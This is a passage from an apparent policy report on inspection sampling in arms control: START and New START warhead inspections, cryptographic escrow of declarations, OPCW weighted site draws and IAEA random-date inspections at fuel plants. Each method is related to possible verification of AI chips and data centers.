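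Inspections could also reveal where some of the legal missiles were. Some people feared that the inspector's country could use even one known location to test a secret missile detector. TRW Method II reveals no locations. Berinati and Henry estimate that Schultis 2 would reveal five locations in 100 inspections, although an inspector who opened only sets honestly declared empty would see no missiles. Schultis suggested that the operator could remove the declared missiles from the chosen set before the inspection. It would bring only one transporter for each declared missile, so it could not also remove an illegal one.

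The study sets no lead time for the other inspections, though the missiles were mobile. The design at the time allowed a missile to dash between shelters, a feature the Pentagon dropped the following month. An operator that learned which shelters the draw had picked could have tried to move an illegal missile out before the inspector arrived.

### What became of the shelters

The Air Force's own early 1981 verification plan did not include a random draw, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. Workers would assemble the missiles in a separate area that Soviet satellites could watch, and bring them in along a special road. Barriers would close off each cluster of 23 shelters, so that nobody could deliver another missile without leaving visible traces. At least once a year, crews would dig away five feet of earth above two ports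 in each shelter's roof and open the ports so that satellites could see inside.

This would have checked every shelter without a neutral party, a list or foreign inspectors on the site. The Air Force estimated that the barriers, roof ports and other additions would cost about $1 billion. GAO thought that watching the assembly and delivery of missiles should be enough to prevent missiles from being added undetected, and that the ports appeared unnecessary.

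President Reagan cancelled the shelters on October 2, 1981, saying, "We will not deploy 200 missiles in 4,600 holes" (Reagan Library, 1981). He argued that the Soviet Union could build more missiles as cheaply as the United States could build shelters, and faster. A limited number of MX missiles would go into existing silos instead. The Air Force had not planned to start preparing the sites before January 1982, so it never built the field of shelters, and inspectors never used the draw.

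## Missile and warhead inspections: declared lists, sealed lists and the inspector's choice

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to open their missiles to each other's inspectors. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed in July 1991, let the inspecting country choose which missile to inspect, instead of drawing numbered balls. It could choose for any reason and did not have to show that the choice was random. New START, which replaced START and entered into force in February 2011, kept this rule.

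Both treaties limited warheads as well as missiles. One missile can carry several warheads, each in its own *reentry vehicle*, a casing that protects it as it descends through the atmosphere. Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone, so inspectors had to check in person.

### From the first notice to the open missile

START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which the US State Department has published, sets out the order of events. At a base with missiles in silos, a warhead inspection goes like this:

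1. The inspecting country announces, at least 16 hours ahead, when its team will land and at which airport. It does not name the base.
2. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team leader names the base.
3. Within an hour, the base has to freeze. Its staff may not open a closed silo, begin removing a missile, or start work on installing or removing the front sections that hold the warheads.
4. The operator brings the team to the base within nine hours of the naming. Its escorts hand over a diagram showing every silo and have one hour for briefings.
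5. The team leader designates one silo in writing. Only then do the escorts explain which route the team will take.
6. The operator has up to eight hours to bring the team to the silo.

The inspectors then see very little. According to the protocol's annex on warhead inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the operator may first cover the warheads, as long as the inspectors can still count them. The inspectors may look for 15 minutes from up to five meters away. If the operator prepared the missile out of their sight, they may also search the vehicle or work site afterwards for removed warheads.

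New START kept this sequence with different deadlines. The table compares the two, using *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the later treaty.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team lands | At least 16 hours | At least 32 hours |
| Team names the base | 4 to 24 hours after landing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Base freezes | Within 1 hour | Within 1 hour |
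| Team reaches the base | Within 9 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Declared number of warheads | One number for each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |
| Inspectors check that the missile has | No more than the declared number | Exactly the declared number |

The last two rows show the main change. START attributed a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a type, so a missile that carried fewer still counted in full. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so at every inspection the escorts had to give the team leader a new written declaration of the number on each deployed missile at the base.

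The two countries also kept a shared database of missiles, launchers and bombers, each with its location, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. They exchanged full data every six months and reported most changes within five days. Changes in the number of warheads were an exception, so a missile could gain or lose a warhead between exchanges without notice. The operator had to commit to a current figure in the written briefing.

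New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and on each one inspectors could open one missile or examine up to three bombers. The other eight, Type Two, covered storage sites, repair shops, test ranges and similar places, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. START had allowed more, with ten warhead inspections and 15 visits to check other data. But START also covered more places, and New START let the United States inspect a greater percentage of Russian facilities each year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

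### What the escorts could work out in advance

The operator learned the inspector's choice in stages, each too late to be of much use. Under New START, each country had two airports for arriving inspectors, and each base was assigned to one of them, so the first notice, which named the airport, ruled out some bases. An operator with too many warheads on some missiles then had at least 32 hours to remove the extras, but it would have had to do so at every base the airport served. Once the team named the base, the operator had an hour before the freeze. It learned which silo the team had chosen only after it could no longer touch the missile.

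Nobody from the inspecting country was at the silo during the freeze, and the inspectors' drive there could take most of a working day. The rule probably worked because missiles are hard to tamper with discreetly. The operator would have had to open the silo, which was itself a violation and which a satellite might have photographed. Tampering in a data center is much harder to see from outside. Someone could swap a chip or edit a log in minutes, so a freeze there would need seals, cameras or inspectors at the doors.

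Both treaties also dealt with the excuse that the chosen item is unavailable, which could ruin any sampling scheme. Under START, if the escorts said that the chosen silo held no missile, the team leader picked another silo. The leader could also send up to four inspectors to check whether the first one was empty, and they could use a satellite receiver to confirm that the escorts had brought them to the right place. If they found a missile, the team could inspect it as well, and this did not count against its quota.

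New START had a similar rule for whole bases. Before the team set out, the escorts had to state how many missiles were present. If fewer than half of the missiles were present at a land-based missile base, or fewer than 30% at a submarine base, the team could inspect the base, choose another served by the same airport, or fly home without using up an inspection.

These are redraws, but they happen openly under published conditions, and the inspector chooses whether to use them. Chip inspections would need a similar rule, because some chips in a large data center are always broken, in transit or out for repair. If the inspector may draw a replacement and also demand to see the broken chip, the operator gains nothing by calling a chip broken.

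### Declaring first, choosing second

Suppose a base has 50 missiles that should carry three warheads each, and the operator has secretly put a fourth on five of them. If the inspector had to name a silo before the operator declared any warhead counts, the operator would give the true figure for that one missile, whether three or four, and no inspection would find a false statement.

When the operator has to declare all 50 missiles first, it has two options. It can report the extra warheads, which then count toward the treaty's limit, or it can lie about five missiles and hope. One missile chosen at random exposes the lie with probability 5/50, or 0.1. If a tenth of the country's missiles carried an extra warhead, and all ten Type One inspections in a year opened a random missile, the chance of finding at least one would be

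1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

After five years it would be above 0.99. The first figure may understate the deterrent, since a country that overloads its missiles presumably wants to keep them overloaded.

The written briefing therefore commits the operator to its warhead counts before it knows which of them the inspector will check. A salted hash does the same for a chip register, but it hides the contents, while the briefing shows them to the inspector. The treaty partners could be open because they had already agreed to share these numbers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, New START was the first arms control treaty under which countries exchanged the number of warheads on each deployed missile or bomber.

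A hash commitment stops the operator from changing its list, but not from changing the missiles to match it. In the example, the operator could declare three warheads on every missile, wait for the inspector's choice and then remove the fourth warhead from the chosen missile. START's freeze explicitly forbids the operator from removing any warhead between the designation and the end of the viewing. A committed chip register would likewise need some control over the chips themselves between the draw and the inspection.

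### Why neither side asked for a provable draw

Neither treaty required the inspector to choose at random, and the inspector often had good reason not to. If satellite photographs suggested that all five overloaded missiles were in one group of ten silos, opening one of those ten would raise the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5. An inspector who chose by lottery could not have used this information.

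An inspector who chooses freely may fall into predictable habits. The drive to a distant silo can take up to eight hours, so a tired team may prefer nearby silos, and an operator that noticed would put its extra warheads on missiles in the distant ones. The inspector can avoid this by rolling dice in private before the trip. The inspector doesn't need to prove to the operator that the choice was random, because a predictable choice harms only the inspector.

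The operator accepted the risk of targeting because the rules left inspectors little to gain from it. An inspector that picked a particular missile out of curiosity would get 15 minutes to view some covered objects. It could do this at most ten times a year, and it could not keep returning to the same place, since New START allowed a second Type One visit in the same year at only two facilities. Each country was both operator and inspector under the same rules, so one that misused its visits could expect the same treatment in return. In the first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russia carried out 17 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

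Chip inspections would meet these conditions only in part. A log of what ran on a chip may reveal far more than a count of warheads does, and an inspector that examines hundreds of chips a year has many chances to steer. A company cannot inspect its regulator in return. Two states with large data centers could inspect each other, though if one had ten times as many chips as the other, equal quotas would give them very different chances of catching a violation. Free choice looks most defensible where inspections are few and the inspector sees only a narrow result, such as whether a log matches a declared training run. Otherwise the operator has a stronger case for a draw that it can check. (Some treaties take a middle course, in which an international body selects sites by a weighted lottery.)

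### The end of New START inspections

The two countries stopped inspecting each other in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed. In August 2022, during talks about restarting, Russia withdrew all its facilities from inspection, citing a clause that lets a country exempt facilities temporarily in exceptional circumstances. *New START ABA* describes a much narrower purpose for the clause. It says the parties agreed that exemptions should be infrequent, and gives as examples an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged by a natural disaster.

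President Putin then suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021, and it expired on February 5, 2026.

The selection rules had worked for about nine years, and none of this was a dispute about which missile an inspector had chosen. A better draw would not have kept the inspections going, because a draw only decides what inspectors see once they are inside. Reciprocity had kept both sides cooperating, but it gave neither side a way to insist on inspections once the other stopped valuing its own. The exemption clause is the more useful warning for anyone drafting rules on chips, because an operator that may exempt whole sites, without a limit on how many or for how long, can avoid every draw without breaking the sampling rules.

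### Sealed declarations

New START's method works only if the operator is willing to show its list. Some countries are unwilling, because a list of weapons and their locations would also be a list of targets.

START had already reduced this problem for missiles on trucks. The team leader first chose one of the *restricted areas* where a base kept its trucks. Only after that choice, the escorts provided a diagram of the launchers parked outside the shelters in that area, and the leader picked one launcher or shelter. The inspector could therefore choose from the whole base while learning the details of only one area.

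Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten, then at Princeton University, took this idea much further in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). Under their scheme, a country commits at the start to a complete declaration of its sites and weapons but reveals the sensitive parts in stages, so that disclosure and inspections can keep pace with diplomacy. Philippe, Glaser and Felten apply the scheme to North Korea, which would otherwise have to disclose everything before receiving much in return. Two nuclear powers could also exchange such declarations.

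A simple version resembles envelopes inside envelopes. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads at 20 sites, with 50 at each. It starts with the individual warhead and works upward:

- For each warhead, it writes down the serial number, type and bunker, adds a salt and computes a hash.
- For each site, it writes down the location and the 50 warhead hashes, adds another salt and hashes the whole record.
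- It then hashes the 20 site hashes together. The result is one short value of 32 bytes, which it hands over on the first day.

If the country later changes the bunker listed for one warhead, that warhead's hash changes, which changes the hash of its site and then the value at the top. The country can still reveal any part of the list without revealing the rest.

| What the country opens | What the inspector learns | What the inspector can check |
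|---|---|---|
| Only the top value | Nothing about the weapons | Nothing yet |
| The 20 site hashes | The number of sites | That the hashes produce the top value |
| One site's record | Its location and the number of warheads there | The number of warheads at the site |
| One warhead's entry | Its serial number, type and bunker | Whether that warhead is there |

A country can make a false declaration by leaving out warheads or by listing warheads that aren't there, perhaps because it has hidden them elsewhere. If the record for a site has 50 entries and the inspectors count 53 warheads, three have no entry, and the country can't add them without changing the top value. If five of the 50 entries are for warheads that aren't there and the inspectors open ten entries at random, they have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five.

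As with a chip register, opening entries can't reveal a site that the country left out. But if a satellite or a defector reveals a suspicious bunker, the inspector can ask the country to open the record that covers it. The country must then produce a record it sealed before anyone asked, or admit that it has none. Without the early commitment, it could add the bunker to its list after being asked and claim it had always meant to declare it.

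Philippe and colleagues pair the escrow with inspections, which must deal with several problems that the cryptography leaves open. The cryptography cannot force a country to reveal the next entry. If relations break down after five sites, the inspector is left with 15 hashes it cannot read. Warheads also move, so the country has to issue new commitments periodically, and each gives it a chance to quietly correct an earlier lie. The inspector should therefore keep every old version and be able to test past ones. Finally, a true entry gives an object's serial number and location but does not prove that the object is a warhead.

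### What sealing would do for a chip register

A sealed register would prevent an inspector from targeting a particular chip, because the inspector couldn't tell which entry stands for it. Suppose an operator shuffles the list of its 100,000 chips, seals each entry and gives the inspector only the hashes. If the inspector wants to see the chip in one particular rack, any 64 entries it picks have a 0.00064 chance of including that chip.

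Secret redraws no longer help the inspector either, because it has no reason to prefer one draw over another if it can't read the entries. This protection lasts for one round, because opened entries reveal which positions hold which chips. The operator would have to reshuffle the register and use new salts before the next inspection.

The inspector's choice must still be unpredictable, because the operator decides the order of the list. The operator can also read the list, so it learns which chip the inspector wants as soon as it hears the position. The freeze would have to begin before the inspector announces that position.

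Sealing also lets the operator pad the list by entering every clean chip twice, each time with a different salt, which hides the repeated serial numbers that anyone would notice on an open register. With 3,630 incriminating chips among 100,000, the list would grow to 196,370 entries, and the chance that a sample of 64 includes an incriminating chip would fall from 0.91 to about 0.70. From the sample alone, the inspector would notice the padding only if it included both entries for a chip, which would happen about 1% of the time. But the inspector can detect padding without reading the list by comparing its length with an independent count of the chips, as inspectors would compare 50 entries with the number of warheads at a site.

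### Choosing the measuring equipment at random

An inspector who opens an entry and finds a sealed container in the right bunker would want to know whether it holds a warhead or a fake. START inspections mostly avoided this question. Inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that certain cruise missiles were not nuclear, and counted covered reentry vehicles without measuring their contents. A detector pointed at a real warhead could record secrets about its design.

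Both sides have reason to distrust such a detector. The operator fears that the inspector's device will store or transmit more than it should. Under START, escorts could examine the inspectors' equipment when it arrived and impound anything they objected to, and only the operator's own staff could use a camera. A country would probably demand more protection than this before it let a foreign detector near a warhead. It might insist on building the device itself and keeping it afterwards, but then the inspector has to fear that the device will show a green light whatever is in the container.

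Two sides that design an inspection device together can still doubt whether the device in use follows that design. The United Kingdom and Norway took this joint approach in a research project that began in 2007. They developed an *information barrier*, a system that measures a container and displays only whether it passed.

In 2010, Duncan MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, examined random selection as a way to check the measuring device used in an inspection. The operator supplies several copies of the device. A random draw picks one for the inspection and another for the inspector to take home, where the inspector's laboratory can dismantle it. The copy that measured the warhead stays with the operator, so it can't carry secrets out of the country.

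How well this works depends on the number of copies the inspector takes home. Suppose the operator supplies ten and rigs one of them. The inspection uses the rigged copy with probability 0.1, and a laboratory that dismantles one copy finds the rigged one with the same probability, so the operator is as likely to succeed as to be caught. If it rigs five, it succeeds with probability

5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 0.28,

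because the copy in use must be rigged and the copy in the laboratory must be clean. The laboratory catches it with probability 0.5. If the inspector takes home four copies instead of one, the same operator succeeds with probability 0.02 and is caught with probability 0.98. This assumes that the laboratory always recognizes a rigged device, which may be optimistic for a modern processor.

The choice of copies doesn't need a joint draw if one side built them all. The copies contain no secrets before the inspection, and the builder has no legitimate interest in which one goes to the laboratory, so the other side can choose. The same reasoning would apply to the monitoring devices that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes for AI chips. If the inspector supplied them, the operator should choose which ones to take apart. A joint draw becomes useful when both sides contributed parts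 and each suspects the other.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection only moves the problem. The laboratory's findings apply to the copy used in the inspection only if neither copy changes after selection. If the operator stores the device chosen for the measurement overnight beforehand, the operator can alter it, and the laboratory will dismantle an unaltered twin. The inspector can't check the used copy afterwards, because it may now hold secret data. Someone therefore has to seal or watch both devices from selection onward, which raises the same question of who built the seals and cameras.

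For a warhead measurement, that watch might last a day or two. A monitoring device on an AI chip would stay in place for years and probably need software updates, so finding nothing wrong with a copy dismantled in the first week would be weak evidence about the copy still in use a year later.

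## Random inspections of chemical plants and nuclear fuel plants

START inspectors could choose a missile for any reason, but two other inspection systems rely partly on chance. In both, an international organization makes the draw. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses a computer program to pick the chemical plants its inspectors will visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried random inspection dates at plants that make fuel for nuclear reactors. Baker's treaty on AI chips would need a similar organization. Governments and experts have argued for decades about how much such an organization should leave to chance.

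### Which chemical plants are on the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to inspection, because many of them could make the ingredients. Three schedules list the chemicals of most concern, but most inspections now take place at "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary organic chemicals and could switch to making more dangerous ones.

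Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, gives the rules for these plants. Each state declares every site that made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year, and updates the declaration every year. The declaration includes each site's address, main activities, approximate number of plants and a rough range for output.

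The Technical Secretariat, which is the OPCW's staff, must then select sites at random, for instance with "specially designed computer software". The annex tells it to weight the draw by three factors:

- an equitable geographical distribution of inspections;
- what the Secretariat knows about each site and its activities;
- proposals from member states, on a basis that they would agree later.

The annex also limits these inspections to two a year at any one site. A state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, or 20 inspections if that is lower. The state limit also counts inspections under Part VIII, which covers plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals (those with large-scale commercial uses). A state with 100 sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and stays there, so an average site in a state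 with 1,000 sites has at most a 2% chance of a visit each year. A similar cap on chip inspections would protect the largest operators most, although they are best able to hide a large training run.

*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) puts the number of inspectable sites in the draw for 2015 at 4,278. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states, 130 of them at other chemical production facilities, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). If the list is still about as long as in 2015, those 130 inspections covered roughly 3% of it.

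The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The Indian delegation, in *Agenda Item 13* (2025), urged it to keep to 241, the usual number before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Director-General has warned that travel costs and poor security in several countries may prevent the OPCW from completing even the 2026 plan. If it has to skip sites it has already drawn, it will need a fixed rule for which ones to skip. Otherwise its staff could choose them, and the selection would no longer be random.

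The state gets at least 120 hours' notice before inspectors reach the plant. Inspectors can take samples, so five days may not be enough to hide what a plant has been making. But a recent OPCW visit shows what can happen when the lead time is much longer. In January 2026 a team went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 gas cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. The Secretariat had been planning the visit since August and had advised Syria to keep the cylinders where they were. When the team arrived, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials later said that they had left the base on December 24 and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. (This was a special mission and involved no draw.)

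### How the OPCW weights the draw

The current method took effect in January 2012, and the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the formulas. The Secretariat first calculates each site's relevance score, known as A15, by multiplying five numbers.

| What the Secretariat looks at | Number |
|---|---|
| Plants at the site that make organic chemicals | The number of plants to the power 1.5, so 1 for one plant and 8 for four |
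| Yearly production | 3 if between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 |
| Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if any plant makes them, otherwise 1 |
| Last inspection | Years since the last inspection divided by 10, or 1 if there was none in the past ten years |

The fourth row matters because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. A site with one plant that makes 500 tonnes of a low-scoring product scores 1. A site with four plants, 5,000 tonnes, the highest product group and a phosphorus compound scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7, or 1,176.

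The Secretariat then splits each state's uninspected sites into three parts by score. The top thirds from all states form pool A, the middle thirds form pool B, and the bottom thirds form pool C. Previously inspected sites go into pool D. For 2015, the OPCW set aside 20% of its 169 inspections for pool D. It took 85% of the rest from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C.

Within a pool, each state gets two sets of points:

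geographical points = 1 + √(number of sites) / 2

technical points = 1 + √(sum of the sites' scores) / 2

The Secretariat divides each state's points by the total for all states. The average of the two results is the chance that a single draw will pick that state.

Suppose pool B contains sites from only two countries. Country X has nine sites, of which eight score 9 and one scores 72. Country Y has one site, which scores 9.

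| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical points | 1 + √9/2 = 2.5 | 1 + √1/2 = 1.5 |
| Geographical share | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Technical points | 1 + √144/2 = 7 | 1 + √9/2 = 2.5 |
| Technical share | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Chance of selection | 0.681 | 0.319 |

Each country's geographical share is then split equally among its sites, and its technical share is split in proportion to their scores. The high-scoring site in X has a 0.219 chance of being chosen, and each of the other eight has a 0.058 chance. To make the draw, a computer could place the sites along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its chance. The eight ordinary sites in X would cover the line up to 0.462, the high-scoring site would continue to 0.681, and the site in Y would take the rest. If the computer then drew the random number 0.75, inspectors would go to Y.

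The site in Y is more than five times as likely to be inspected as a site in X with the same score. It is also more likely to be inspected than the site that scores eight times as high. This happens because the square roots and the extra point in each formula favor countries with few sites.

The score depends largely on what the state declares. If a state left out a site's phosphorus plant, the site's score would be divided by seven, although inspectors might still discover the plant if they visited. The state could also file late, which the OPCW acknowledges can keep a site out of the draw. An inspector of AI chips would face the same problem if they gave more weight to, say, the newest chips or the busiest racks and relied on the operator for that information.

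### The dispute over the weights

The OPCW began inspecting these plants in 2000. From 2002 to 2007 it first drew a state, with an equal chance for each, and then a site in that state. In the example above, the only site in Y would have had a 50% chance of selection.

The number and type of plants in a country did not affect its chance of selection. States with few sites therefore had reason to object, as did states that wanted more inspections at the most worrying plants. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) traces the proposals that followed. In March 2004, the United States and Switzerland suggested a formula that let states award nomination points to particular sites. Two later proposals, from diplomats leading the talks, also included nominations.

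Nominations would let the OPCW use what governments know. A state's intelligence service may have noticed unusual purchases by a plant that looks harmless in its declaration. But several allies could also target a rival country by nominating its plants, and so have inspectors sent there repeatedly without giving any evidence. Under a weighted lottery, they could describe the result as random.

Any member state with a specific suspicion can already request a challenge inspection of a particular place. No state requested one in 2024, according to the OPCW (2025). Governments may be reluctant to make an open accusation, which is one reason a quiet nomination might appeal to them.

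The states never agreed on how nominations should work. In May 2007 the Director-General introduced a simpler method that used only geography and the Secretariat's own information. The new method, which applied from the 2008 inspections, replaced the two steps with one and introduced the square roots. The pools came in 2012, after member states asked for more inspections at relevant sites. The Director-General described both methods as interim measures until the states agreed on a permanent one.

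Sengupta and Hassan tested whether the geographical formula could be justified mathematically. They looked for the rule that would catch violations in the largest number of countries, because they considered one violation enough to start a closer investigation of a country. In one comparison, the ideal rule would catch 0.982 countries on average and the OPCW's formula 0.978, so another rule could improve on it only slightly. The formula also did better than both earlier ones. But they reached this result by assuming, partly for "political correctness", that every inspection has the same chance of finding a violation. This assumption removes the main reason for weighting by information. They also had no data on violations, since none of the 521 inspections before 2008 had found one.

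The pools seem to have had a smaller effect than the OPCW hoped. In 2011 it expected 54% of inspections to take place at sites with scores of at least 100, but the figure for the 2022 plan was 40%, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). That is still well above the 22% of inspectable sites with such scores. Within a pool, the score made little difference. Sites with scores below 10 made up 14% of pool A but 25% of the sites drawn from it, probably because the formulas favor countries with few sites.

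Spreading inspections evenly across countries has also been difficult. The OPCW aims to inspect at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of the states that have inspectable industrial sites, and its plan for 2022 covered 42 of 79, or 53%. Asian states had 59% of the sites and were due to receive 51% of the inspections. Some of the imbalance comes from the caps, because when a state reaches its cap, the OPCW gives the remaining inspections to the next sites drawn, which may be in countries with far fewer plants.

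The draw also has few or no uninspected sites left to pick in three-quarters of the states with inspectable sites, while four or five states still have many. Some states have complained about frequent return visits. In 2019 the OPCW changed the method to make a quick return less likely, and the number of states due for inspection the following year rose to 46. The OPCW (2013) warned that the Schedule 3 draw could also lead to especially frequent inspections in states with only one inspectable site.

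### Whether a member state can check a draw

Gulay and Forman, who both worked at the OPCW, describe the draw. Staff run several simulations, look at how the results are spread across pools and regions, correct the data where necessary, and then freeze it. The Director-General runs the program, and the Secretariat passes the official selection report to the branch that plans the inspections.

A member state can check some of this. The formulas are public, and the Secretariat must give a state the other states' lists of sites on request. Those lists include the number of plants, their main activities and their production ranges, which is most of the information needed to calculate the score. A state could therefore estimate how many inspections it should receive. It can also compare the overall results in the OPCW's yearly reports with what the method should produce.

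These checks would reveal only a large bias. In the plan for 2022, states with between 105 and 160 sites were due to receive from two to nine inspections. If a state would receive an average of five inspections a year, chance alone will give it eight or more in about 13% of years. An official could therefore send three extra inspections to a disliked country without the total looking suspicious.

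Gulay and Forman mention no outside witness and no published seed that would let a state repeat the draw. The simulations make this gap more important. Testing a program on real data before using it is sensible, but a member state that received only the final list could not tell such tests from hidden redraws.

The OPCW can't simply publish the seed on the day of the draw. It makes its selection before the year begins, so anyone with the seed and the data could work out which plants to expect inspectors at for the next twelve months. It could delay the proof instead:

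1. The Secretariat freezes the data and publishes commitments to the data and to a secret number.
2. It waits for a public random value that it cannot control, and hashes this value with its secret number to get the seed.
3. It runs the program once and keeps the result to itself.
4. When the year's inspections are over, it opens the commitments, and member states repeat the draw.

The Secretariat could not choose the result, and nobody outside it could predict the inspections. In the last step, it would have to show states the full data, which might include information that some of them consider confidential. Chip inspectors could use the same delay to draw a whole year's sites in advance. They would still need a separate draw for the chips at each site, because a list of chips made months before the visit can leak.

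### Random dates at nuclear fuel plants

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Material constantly passes through a plant that makes reactor fuel. Uranium hexafluoride arrives in cylinders, the plant turns it into powder and then pellets, and it ships the finished fuel in bundles of rods called assemblies. Inspectors who count the stock once a year would miss a cylinder that came in March and was gone by April. Checking every movement takes far more work. The IAEA reported in 1987 that doing so for one group of Canadian plants and reactors would take between 250 and 1,000 inspector-days a year.

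Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, describe a cheaper method that Gordon and Sanborn proposed in 1984 for plants that enrich uranium. It works as follows:

1. The operator declares the nuclear material in each cylinder to a "mailbox", and cannot change the declaration afterwards.
2. It keeps the cylinder at the plant for an agreed period, the *residence time*.
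3. The inspectors draw up a schedule of possible visits, so that every cylinder is present for at least one of them.
4. They choose some of these dates at random and come only then.

As with New START's written briefings, the operator commits itself before it knows what the inspectors will check. During a visit, the inspectors can measure any cylinder present and compare the result with what the operator declared in the mailbox. A *short-notice random inspection* takes place on a randomly chosen date with very little warning.

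In 1989 and 1990, the IAEA tried random inspections on two hours' notice at a General Electric fuel plant in the United States. The trial had no proper mailbox, so the operator could presumably have corrected a false record after hearing that inspectors were on their way. The IAEA could not reach its goal of verifying all the material that entered and left the plant.

A similar trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in 1993 added the missing part. The plant declared its values for cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and finished fuel assemblies twice, once by fax to the IAEA and once to an on-site computer that would show any tampering. Inspectors made eight visits at random times over about six months. They used instruments that measure the material without damaging it to look for cylinders and assemblies with some or all of their uranium missing.

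A made-up example shows how likely eight visits are to catch cheating. Suppose the plant holds every item for a week, and the inspectors visit once in each of eight weeks chosen randomly from 26. Each item then has an 8/26, or 0.31, chance of being there for a visit. If four of the 40 items present are false and the inspectors measure ten at random, they find at least one false item with probability 0.70. An operator that cheats in only one week gets caught with probability 0.31 × 0.70, or about 0.22. If it cheats this way in five different weeks, the chance rises to about 0.72.

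The Westinghouse trial was largely successful, but a small percentage of items left the plant or went into the production process before inspectors had a chance to see them. An operator planning to cheat would choose those items. The holding period therefore has to apply to every item, even when a customer is waiting. Baker's minimum period before a site may ship a chip serves the same purpose.

ABB Atom, a fuel plant in Sweden, took part in a third trial in 1995 and 1996. It could plan its work well enough to declare a week's material in advance, and inspectors could get into the production area within 30 minutes. They tracked batches for particular customers, which avoided the problem of short residence times. But an operator might have been able to substitute material from one batch for another, and the inspectors lacked the resources to take enough measurements. The report on the trial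 was still very optimistic and found that the operator liked the method.

These inspections mainly randomize the date. Inspectors choose individual items after reaching the plant, when the declarations are fixed and the operator has little time to move anything. They do not need to prove that the date was random, because an inspectorate that picked the dates it preferred would still see the same plant the same number of times. START inspectors did not have to justify their choice of missile for much the same reason. An operator has more reason to worry about the choice of items if some of them contain trade secrets.

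AI chip inspections could use random dates too. A data center might commit to a hash of its usage records every evening, keep the records and the chips for a month, and let inspectors arrive on a random day. If the inspectors selected the chips by random draw when they arrived, the operator would have only minutes to react.

How often inspectors should come depends on how long it takes to cheat. In 1983 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project agreed on unannounced visits to plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, which Sanborn and Lu call the first formal adoption of random inspections. Inspectors would enter the centrifuge hall between four and 12 times a year on average, depending on how quickly each plant's operator could rearrange its machines to make a significant amount of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. For chips, the frequency would depend on how long a forbidden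 training run takes and how long its traces survive.

### Equal treatment or better information

Random inspection dates reduce the work at each plant, but the IAEA still has to decide how to divide its inspectors among countries. Gruemm explained in 1984 that the agency treated all facilities of the same type alike, whichever country they were in.

The best argument for this is that inspectors do not have to judge governments. A country with nothing to hide can accept visits more easily when its neighbors get the same ones, and it can't claim that the inspectors are acting on a rival's accusations. Equal treatment also protects against mistakes about which countries to suspect. An agency that sends most of its inspectors to countries it already suspects will be slow to notice a violation anywhere else, and a violator will try hard to look trustworthy. In 1984, a group of IAEA consultants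 supported more tests of random selection but did not recommend changing the inspection criteria according to a country's nuclear industry.

The argument against equal treatment is that the inspection budget is limited. Petit argued in 1987 that the IAEA could not keep up with the growing number of facilities if it inspected all similar ones equally, and suggested drawing at random which activities to carry out at each. Higginbotham, Gupta and De Montmollin had gone further in 1985, proposing that the IAEA look at each country as a whole and spend more effort on the most sensitive material. Fuel-grade uranium would need less attention than material that could go directly into a weapon. Treating facilities equally despite this difference wastes inspections on places where a violation would matter least.

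Travel time strengthens the argument against visiting every plant. Suppose an agency has 20 inspector-days for ten plants, and each visit uses up one day on travel. Visiting all ten leaves ten days for measurements, while visiting five chosen at random leaves 15. Markin found in 1988 that choosing facilities at random could raise the chance of detection when every visit uses up a fixed amount of inspection time.

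But the agency then has nothing to report about the five plants it did not visit. When consultants met again in 1991, they endorsed the technical basis for random inspections but asked how the IAEA should report on facilities that the draw had missed. They also worried about keeping the plans secret and about inspectors' morale. The reporting problem would also arise with chips, because a treaty partner may want to hear that a particular data center has complied, and a clean sample from other sites is only indirect evidence of that.

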